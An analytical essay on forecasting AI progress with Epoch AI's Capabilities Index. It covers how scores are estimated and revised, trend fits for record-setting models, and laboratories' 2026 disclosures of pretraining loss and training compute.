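The scale can also be compared with time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five ECI points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data.

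### Why old scores change

Epoch AI recalculates the whole index each time it adds a model or a benchmark. A new result can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which changes the score of every model tested on that benchmark. In Epoch AI's early data, o3 scored 144.3 at its high setting, compared with 147.1 in the later list of record models. Some of the increase may come from the switch to using each model's strongest results.

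A change of almost three points matters to a forecaster because it equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. A forecast that a model will reach a certain ECI by a certain date therefore needs to specify which version of the index will be used to judge it. Epoch AI has also left open the possibility of changing the two anchors, which could renumber the entire scale.

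The estimated difficulty of new benchmarks is especially likely to change. At first, few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are.

### How the choice of benchmarks matters

One number can summarise many abilities because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single general dimension dominates the data. The second most important pattern was "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and maths, which is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

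Epoch AI calculates separate ECIs for maths and software engineering, on the same scale as the general one. A model with a maths ECI of 160 does as well on maths benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models usually scored higher on the software index than on the general one, and lower on the maths index. An index with more coding tests would therefore favour Claude. The maths gap may be closing, as it was less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

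The index weights can also depend on how designers divide questions into benchmarks. Each benchmark enters the calculation as one overall score, so splitting a test into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

Ho and colleagues checked how much the choice of benchmarks mattered by recalculating the results 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. In 95% of cases, the best models improved by between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year on the original scale, or about 10 to 15 ECI points. The general upward trend therefore doesn't depend on a few tests. But every selection came from the same collection, which Ho and colleagues think probably favours maths and reasoning, so this check can't establish how the trend would change if the index included many more tests of skills such as running a business.

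Developers can also train their models to score well on well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing scores on benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with scores on benchmarks they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, or about three ECI points, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

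A developer might also publish only its best results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by using independent leaderboards and running some tests itself. Results depend on prompt wording and other settings. They also vary from one run to the next, so Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on some benchmarks and averages the scores.

### Does capability have a unit?

A more basic objection is that general capability, unlike length or time, has no natural unit. The distance between two ECI scores depends on the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose partly for its simplicity. On that curve, an improvement from 80% to 90% on a benchmark counts for exactly twice as much as one from 50% to 60%, whereas on a straight line they would count the same. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted the scores about as well, so the data don't determine how far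 apart the models really are.

The calculation also assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. This assumption makes it possible to distinguish better models from easier tests. Benchmark designers try to make tests that separate the best models of the day, so the tests change as the models do. If newer tests follow a different curve, that difference could account for part of any apparent acceleration in AI progress.

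Even a perfect measure of benchmark performance would not measure how useful a model is. A 10-point rise could make a model far more valuable to an employer or hardly change its value, depending on how closely the tests resemble the job.

Epoch AI calls absolute values on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) "meaningless by themselves" and recommends comparing models. It describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that a steeper trend indicates faster progress, though other things people care about need not rise linearly with the ECI.

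The claim that equal gains are equally impressive is hard to defend because it depends on the choice of curve. The order of the models depends on it much less. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, but most models would keep their rank. Predictions of when a new model will take the record are therefore less sensitive to the choice of curve than claims that progress has doubled in speed. Predictions of when models will reach a particular score are somewhat sensitive to it, since stretching the scale can bend a straight trend. The effect should be small over a few points but could be large over several years.

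### Other combined indices

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler method. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a weighted average of nine tests, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. The company runs the tests itself under standard conditions, so it doesn't have to combine results from different sources. But it chooses the weights, and it replaces tests as models improve, which makes long trends difficult to follow. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 on version 4.0 at the end of May 2026, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*. About two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 56 on version 4.1, so a forecaster who joined the two versions would see a decline even though the model had not changed.

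Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, sometimes called the AECI, using the same method but adding its own test results. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, it was first published in the system card (a technical report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The index covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 on both. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Anthropic's score for o3 as 149, about two points higher than in Epoch AI's list.

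## Extending the index's trend to date the next record

The date an ECI trend gives for the next record depends on which record-setting models the line is fitted to and where it starts. Epoch AI has published two fits that differ on both.

### Two fits of the same index

Epoch AI's newer fit uses scores as of 1 September 2026. It separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from non-reasoning models, and fits a straight line to the record-setting models in each group. The 13 reasoning records, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the 10 non-reasoning records, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

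The two lines overlap in time by more than five months, and the fit doesn't require them to meet. The reasoning line starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when the other line is at about 132.6. The fit therefore includes a jump of almost five points, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace, as well as a steeper slope.

Epoch AI's older fit, made from data up to December 2025, is a single line with one bend. It covers the 17 models that held the overall record from December 2021 onwards, without sorting them. Analysts tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an acceleration of 85%, which Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

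### Why the breaks fall in different months

The April bend comes five months before the first reasoning models, mainly because the two segments have to join, so the fit can't show a jump. OpenAI's o1 scored far above the old trend in December 2024, and a joined line can get that high only by steepening early. This also helps explain why the later slope is 15.5 points a year rather than 14.

The starting points explain much of the difference between the earlier slopes. The 17 records begin with models from 2021 and 2022, when the top score rose from 104 to 119 in just over three months. The non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4, after which the record barely moved for a year.

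The date of the bend also depends on a single model. The December data list a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024, which made it the record at the time. In the September table, a version released on 24 September 2024 has nearly the same score, and the May version has only 127.2. Moving the 132.3 score to September puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet back on the list of records and shifts the best-fitting bend to about mid-May.

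The evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for when it did. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, a bent line outperformed a straight one in 80–90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the bent line's extra parameters. Epoch AI's 90% range for the date of the bend spans 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024, and ends before the first reasoning model was released. The same method applied to METR's time horizons put the acceleration in October 2024.

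A forecaster could not have detected the April 2024 bend when it happened. Even o1-mini, that September, scored 136.6, which is inside the 90% band around the non-reasoning line. The first record clearly above the band was o1, which scored 142.7 against an upper limit of about 139. Good evidence of a change was therefore not available until at least eight months after the fitted date, and even then it came from only one model.

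Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends more fairly by testing their predictions. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, to the early data and checked each curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best overall on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of maths tests. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

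This procedure fits the curves without later scores, but the analysts, working in 2026, already knew that reasoning models had arrived. The ECI test starts in June 2024, when a forecaster had no reasoning models to fit a line to.

### A worked projection

A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have used the nine reasoning records from o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro. The scores used here are from the September 2026 table.

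| Record model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 |

The straight line with the smallest squared errors is:

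ECI = 137.9 + 13.1 × years since 12 September 2024

Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, 1.74 years after the starting date. At 13.1 points a year, the line rises 22.8 points in that time, from 137.9 to 160.7. Fable 5 scored 162.5, which is 1.8 points above the line and about 50 days ahead of it.

| Record model | Release | Line | Score | Early by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 156.2 | On time |
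| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.2 | 158.6 | 5 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.0 | 161.7 | 11 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 160.7 | 162.5 | 7 weeks |

None of the four was late, which suggests the line was slightly too shallow. Adding them to the fit raises the slope to 14 points a year, the figure Epoch AI reports.

### The scores a forecaster would have had

The table contains re-estimated scores that nobody had in December 2025, so this is not a true test. The clearest example is GPT-5.2 Pro. In an earlier comparison of American and Chinese models, Epoch AI gave it about 152, below the 154 then listed for Gemini 3 Pro. It became a record only when later estimates raised its score to 155.1.

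The December 2025 data allow a better test. They contain eight reasoning records, ending with Gemini 3 Pro, and the line through these records rises 13.5 points a year from 137.6. The fairest comparison is with the scores published soon after each later release. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* reported one in the spring, and ProPakistani reported 161 for Fable 5 in June. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the first autumn scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced the score for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief* two days after the model's release.

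| Record model | Release | Line from December 2025 data | Early published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.1 | 161 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 164.2 | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Between 1 September and 23 October 2026 | 164.2–166.1 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 166.8 | 174 |

The first three forecasts were within half a point of the published score, and GPT-6 Astra scored at most about two points above the line. That is a very good result for a line fitted to eight data points, and some of it is luck. The published scores are rounded to whole numbers, which can shift them by up to half a point, or about two weeks on the trend line.

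The line also did better than Epoch AI's bent line from the same December data. Extended to 9 June, the bent line gives 162.9 instead of 161.1. A forecaster using it would have expected Fable 5's score about six weeks sooner.

Re-estimating the scores could have changed the outcome of a bet. GPT-5.5 Pro's score was 159 in the spring, 160 in June and 161.7 in the September table. A bet that the record would pass 160 by the end of April would have lost on the spring score but won on the September one.

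### Autumn 2026

Fable 5.2 broke the pattern when it arrived on 9 November 2026 with a score of 174. The December line doesn't reach 174 until late May 2027, more than six months later. Epoch AI's newer line is only slightly closer, giving about 168 for 9 November with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2's score is at the top of the range.

Changes in the index may explain part of the surprise. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's article and 166 in the newsletter of 23 October, and Astra rose from 166 to 169 by 11 November. The switch to Bayesian statistics that autumn moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, according to Bogaart and colleagues. New test results probably account for much of the rest. If all scores near the top had risen by three points, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the older version, which is still four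 points above the December line, or nearly four months early.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 joint first with Astra on 23 October, ahead of Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. After the change of method, Epoch AI gave a 72% probability that Astra is the more capable model. Whether Opus 5.5 counts as a record therefore depends on fractions of a point and on which model came out first. If its score is close to Astra's 169, it was about three points above the trend line, though the change of scale makes this uncertain too.

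OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the model second on its own index, and that ranking gives no reason to expect a new ECI record.

Fable 5.2 alone isn't enough evidence to conclude that the pace of progress has changed. If the newer trend line is right, about one record in 20 should still land above the interval, and there were at least three chances for that in the autumn. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI is speeding up AI research, but add that the score is "just one data point".

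### Converting points into time

The conversion is a division:

Days = points × 365 ÷ points gained per year

At 14 points a year, one point takes 26 days. Errors of two or three points are ordinary for the ECI, and they shift the forecast date by seven or eleven weeks. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is more than five months of progress.

Epoch AI's prediction interval for the next record is even wider, because it includes both the uncertainty in the scores and the scatter of models around the line. Analysts built it by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index. The interval spans 8 points for June 2026, or about seven months at the trend's pace, and 10 points for 1 January 2027, or about nine months. That is far too wide to support a forecast to the nearest week.

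The forecast date depends as much on the slope as on the score. At the old pace of 6 points a year, a three-point error in the score would shift the date by six months. An average slope can also be a poor guide to a particular gap. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of 8 points between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026. At 14 points a year, that gap would equal almost seven months, rather than the four in the paper's title. They compare it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

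The forecast date needs a second adjustment because the line rises every day, while the record stays flat until somebody releases a better model. On 31 August 2026, Epoch AI's line stood at about 165, but the record was still Fable 5's 162.5. From a randomly chosen day between the releases of o1-mini and Fable 5, the average wait for the next record was 32 days. If every record fell exactly on the line, a forecaster should add about a month to the date when the line reaches the chosen score. Some models land above the line, so the right adjustment is smaller.

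### How often the record falls

The 13 reasoning records in the September table span 635 days, so the 12 gaps between them average 53 days. The shortest gap was 16 days, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3, and the longest was 104 days, ending with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* covers a longer period and reports a similar figure, a median of about seven weeks at the top. The lead had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024.

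The pace continued in the autumn. Fable 5.1, Astra and Fable 5.2 each set a new record within 153 days of Fable 5, an average of one every 51 days. But the first took 84 days. No model released in July or August beat Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dates Fable 5.1 to 1 September.

It is easy to forecast that there will be a new record within two months. On 85% of the days between the releases of o1-mini and Fable 5.1, the next record was no more than 60 days away, so a forecaster who made this prediction every day would have looked skilled without knowing anything about the next model.

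Some of those records were also set by very small margins. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points and o3-pro beat o3 by 0.5, both well within the uncertainty of the scores. If a record has to beat the previous one by at least a point, the average gap between records up to GPT-5.5 Pro rises to 65 days.

The size of the jump is much harder to predict. The gains in the table average 2.2 points but range from 0.3 to 6.0, the largest being o1's gain over o1-mini. Fable 5.2 then gained 5 points on Astra. A longer wait doesn't reliably bring a bigger gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the longest gap and gained 2.0 points, while o3 followed the shortest and gained 2.4.

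Predicting which company would set the next record used to be fairly easy. A forecaster who always named OpenAI would have been right for nine of the 12 records after o1-mini. Then Anthropic set three of the four records from June to November 2026, a change that the trend line did not predict, and the same forecaster would have been right only once.

### Are records a fair sample?

A record score reflects both a good model and some luck, so a trend line through records sits higher than one through typical frontier models. This bias mostly cancels out when dating the next record, because that model will also be selected for its high score. The bias stops cancelling if the selection changes, for example when companies release more models. One of them is then more likely to get a lucky high score, so the record rises faster even if typical models don't improve any faster.

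Epoch AI checked this in its April report by repeating the analysis with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also used daily values, so that months with many releases would not count for more than others. Its broad conclusions did not change.

Those checks support the claim that progress accelerated, but the exact slope depends on which versions of the models are counted. Five of the 13 reasoning records are "Pro" versions of OpenAI models, which use more computing on each answer. The Pro version scored 0.3 points above the ordinary one for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Scores rose about 12 points a year from GPT-5 to the ordinary GPT-5.5, and more than 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Part of the recent trend therefore reflects OpenAI's willingness to sell slower and more expensive answers, and those gains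 could shrink or grow separately from the rest.

### Training towards the tests

A forecast of the index can still work when developers train towards benchmarks. If they put the same effort into this every year, the past trend already includes its effect. The forecast fails if the effort changes, or if Epoch AI adds tests that developers haven't prepared for.

An index forecast is harder to defend as a forecast of usefulness, because the three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration lean heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training has not focused on that setting. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

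Even within those two fields, the record holder may not be the best model for a given job. When Astra first took the general record with 166, it scored 170 on the maths index but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A correct forecast of that record would not have helped a company waiting for a better programming model.

Epoch AI's statistical model can't handle perfect scores, so Epoch replaces scores of 100% with 99.9% before fitting the index. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the choice of cut-off affects the results. As the best models get perfect marks on more tests, that choice could shift their index scores even when their test results stay the same.

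### A change the line can't foresee

The arrival of reasoning models is the hardest development to predict with a straight line. Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models, extended from February 2025, would have reached only about 144 by June 2026, nearly 19 points below Fable 5's score. It would not have reached that score until spring 2029, almost three years late. Handling the scores more carefully would not have prevented this error, because the earlier data contained no reasoning models.

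Choosing an accelerating curve instead wouldn't have solved the problem. Before o1, recent data gave little reason to expect faster progress. A forecaster who assumes acceleration without evidence will be wrong whenever progress stays steady, as it did from late 2024 to the summer of 2026.

Forecasters can notice a change in the trend sooner by also watching models that don't set records. After o1 scored above the old band in December 2024, the next record took more than three months. But OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, released only six weeks after o1, also scored above the band. The same check applies to Fable 5.2. If other companies' next models also score well above the old line, the trend has probably steepened, even if none of them sets a record.

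## What laboratories have disclosed about training compute and unreleased models

Forecasters build index trends from released models, so they learned of Claude Fable 5.2's jump only when customers did. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements that included unreleased models. Anthropic also disclosed that most of its 2026 models had needed surprisingly little compute, which bears directly on forecasts based on data centres.

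### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki accepted that publishing the loss would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

The published figures are for "log-perplexity", another name for the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text, then averaging the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

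GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month scored 0.732. Raschka's formula converts these scores into the probability each model typically gave the correct token, which was about 40% for GPT-4, 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% for the unreleased model.

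Most of that improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted a line with one bend to the released models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI's unreleased model was about ten weeks ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

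Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If the new pace continued from the unreleased model's score, OpenAI would reach that range between early February and late March 2027. But the new pace had lasted only nine months when he published the data.

The bend in the curve may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has this concern. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

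OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. If the new tokenizer divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict. GPT-4o would then look worse against GPT-4 than it really was, and the early decline in loss would look too slow. But a change made in 2024 can't explain why loss dropped so quickly in 2026.

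The test text could explain some of that drop, because it comes from OpenAI's own codebase. If OpenAI trained its newer models on a larger share of code, their loss would fall faster on this test than on ordinary prose.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

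机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the numbers behind Anthropic's charts and describes a marked steepening in 2026. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or about 0.017 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Fable 5.2 in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.237, or about 0.022 a year. If the second period ends with Anthropic's newest unreleased model instead, the rate is about 0.04 a year, roughly two and a half times the earlier rate. These numbers point to some acceleration in pretraining, but much less than OpenAI's and nothing close to sevenfold.

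The table adds scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. 机器之心 dates Fable 5.1 to August, while Artificial Analysis gives its release date as 1 September.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
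| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic had a model stronger than Fable 5.2 in September, six to ten weeks before it released Fable 5.2. By November its best unreleased model was 6.9 points ahead. Anthropic's releases gained 9.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, so 6.9 points is about three and a half months of progress at that pace.

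That gap is useful to forecasters because they can't find it in an index of released models. They can't get a release date from it, however, because Anthropic's staff already use the November model, but the company could keep it internal and release a later one instead.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on the same index, three points below Fable 5.2. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in the settings available to the public, so the real difference may be smaller.

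### Where loss and capability part

Even with access to loss figures, a forecaster couldn't infer a model's capability from them. Anthropic's reply includes several cases in which loss and capability didn't change together. In the table below, each company's losses are on its own scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
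| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models gained more than ten points with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the same way between GPT-4o and o3, when OpenAI trained them to reason. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower because it had not been trained to reason.

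Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Post-training can add a great deal to a base model, and the amount varies. Anthropic's August model is a small example of this, as it had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less on the index.

A forecaster could not have used a fixed ratio to convert falls in loss into index points. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose 27 points while loss fell by 0.141. According to 机器之心, METR found that the ECI had not accelerated nearly as much as OpenAI's loss. A forecaster who expected index scores to rise seven times faster because loss was falling seven times faster would have been badly wrong.

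Loss is still a useful early signal, since a laboratory can measure it before post-training starts, but outsiders would need laboratories to keep publishing it. Pachocki wants each laboratory to adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until it can monitor its models well enough. If laboratories did this, the published figures could become less reliable. Kaplan objects that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse, for example by changing the last part of pretraining. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would give up little by doing this.

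### Less than 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 4 December that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train its models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he expected the disclosure to put Anthropic at some disadvantage to its competitors but thought the issue had become too important to keep secret.

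The figure is an upper limit that Anthropic chose because of state laws. California and New York both use 10^26 FLOP to define the frontier models they regulate, and since June 2026 Anthropic has argued for a threshold ten times lower. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites a later clarification that the figure includes post-training, so the total already counts any heavy reinforcement learning.

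At the usual 16-bit rule of thumb of 10^21 FLOP a month for each H100:

100,000 H100s × 1 month × 10^21 = 10^26 FLOP

1,000,000 H100-equivalents × 3 days ≈ 10^26 FLOP

A site with a million H100-equivalents could complete about 120 training runs of this size in a year. Colossus 1 already had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, more than a year before Anthropic released any of these models. The opening of a larger site therefore can't explain when they became possible.

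A company would more likely train such a model over several months on fewer chips. Over three months, it would need about 33,000 H100s. Vladimir Nesov estimates that 200,000 H100s draw 300 megawatts, so 33,000 would draw about 50 megawatts. Epoch AI's satellite database misses many sites below 100 megawatts, so a forecaster who relied only on the database could miss the site where a company trained a frontier model.

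### The models the statement leaves out

The word "most" allows exceptions, but Anthropic did not name any. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov reads the statement as consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below that limit, and possibly Opus 5 was too.

If he is right, the disclosure may not apply to any of the models that matter most to an index forecast. Every Claude model that clearly set an ECI record in 2026 was a Fable. The models that "advanced the frontier" with less than 10^26 FLOP may have done so in some other respect, such as programming.

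In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Mythos's leap in ability might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. That could still be true if Mythos is one of the exceptions.

The statement covers only released Claude models and gives no figure for the three unreleased ones or for other developers' models. Training compute also normally excludes failed runs and experiments, and it can exclude the compute used to train a larger model that helped to train a smaller one. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the base model behind Mythos. When a small model depends on a much larger one in this way, its own training compute understates the total needed to produce it.

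### How earlier estimates compare

Nesov had estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, at least three times what the disclosure allows for any Opus model below the limit. His method was to work out a model size consistent with Anthropic's prices and profit margins, and then the compute suited to a model of that size. With 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each:

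6 × (650 × 10^9) × 120 × (650 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure he revised both numbers, to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × 60 × (450 × 10^9) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

He also now assumes that Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000. To keep the smaller model consistent with Anthropic's profit margins, he has to assume that the company's chips run less efficiently when serving customers.

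The original estimate was about four times the new one, a modest error for an outsider who has to guess both the hardware and the training time. The new numbers are also estimates. Nesov chose them to fit the ceiling, and an Opus model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would fit it equally well.

He also revised his estimates for larger models. He had expected the first frontier model of 2027 to need about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. He now guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027, will need about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

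Epoch AI's projection of the number of large models is harder to score. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP released by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a pessimistic scenario and about 80 in an optimistic one. It counts all versions built on one pretraining run as a single model. The first model above that threshold was Grok 3, released in February 2025.

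On Nesov's reading, that rule would give Anthropic only about two entries on the list, one for the Mythos and Fable family and one for Opus 5.5. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 had the same pretraining loss, which suggests that they share a base model, and Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is the same model with more pretraining. Other developers would have to supply nearly all of the remaining 28 entries.

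Nobody can complete the count from public data. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* republishes Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, but about half of the models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra. According to Our World in Data, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google made the seven models with the highest estimates. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that it uses less computing than people assume.

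Epoch AI's projection also assumed that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 to about 3 × 10^27 by September 2026, three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If that estimate is right and no developer secretly trained a larger model, the largest run has grown only about 1.7-fold a year since Grok 4. This slower growth and Anthropic's disclosure both make a count below 30 more likely, though they don't rule out the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

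Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores, which may have made errors like these more likely. This method overestimates compute for any company that trains more efficiently than its rivals, and Anthropic believes it is such a company.

### How fast methods improve

A company can advance the frontier without larger training runs through algorithmic progress, which is any change in method that reaches the same capability with less training compute, such as a better model design or better training data. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Epoch AI's more cautious central estimate is a factor of three.

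If training methods become sixfold more efficient each year, another developer could match Grok 4 with less than 10^26 FLOP by June 2026, eleven months after its release. At threefold a year, that would take until the end of 2026. Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 had to surpass Grok 4. If they used less than 10^26 FLOP, either methods improved faster than sixfold a year or Anthropic was more efficient than xAI from the start.

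Experiments with public methods show the compute needed falling much more slowly. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better models and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

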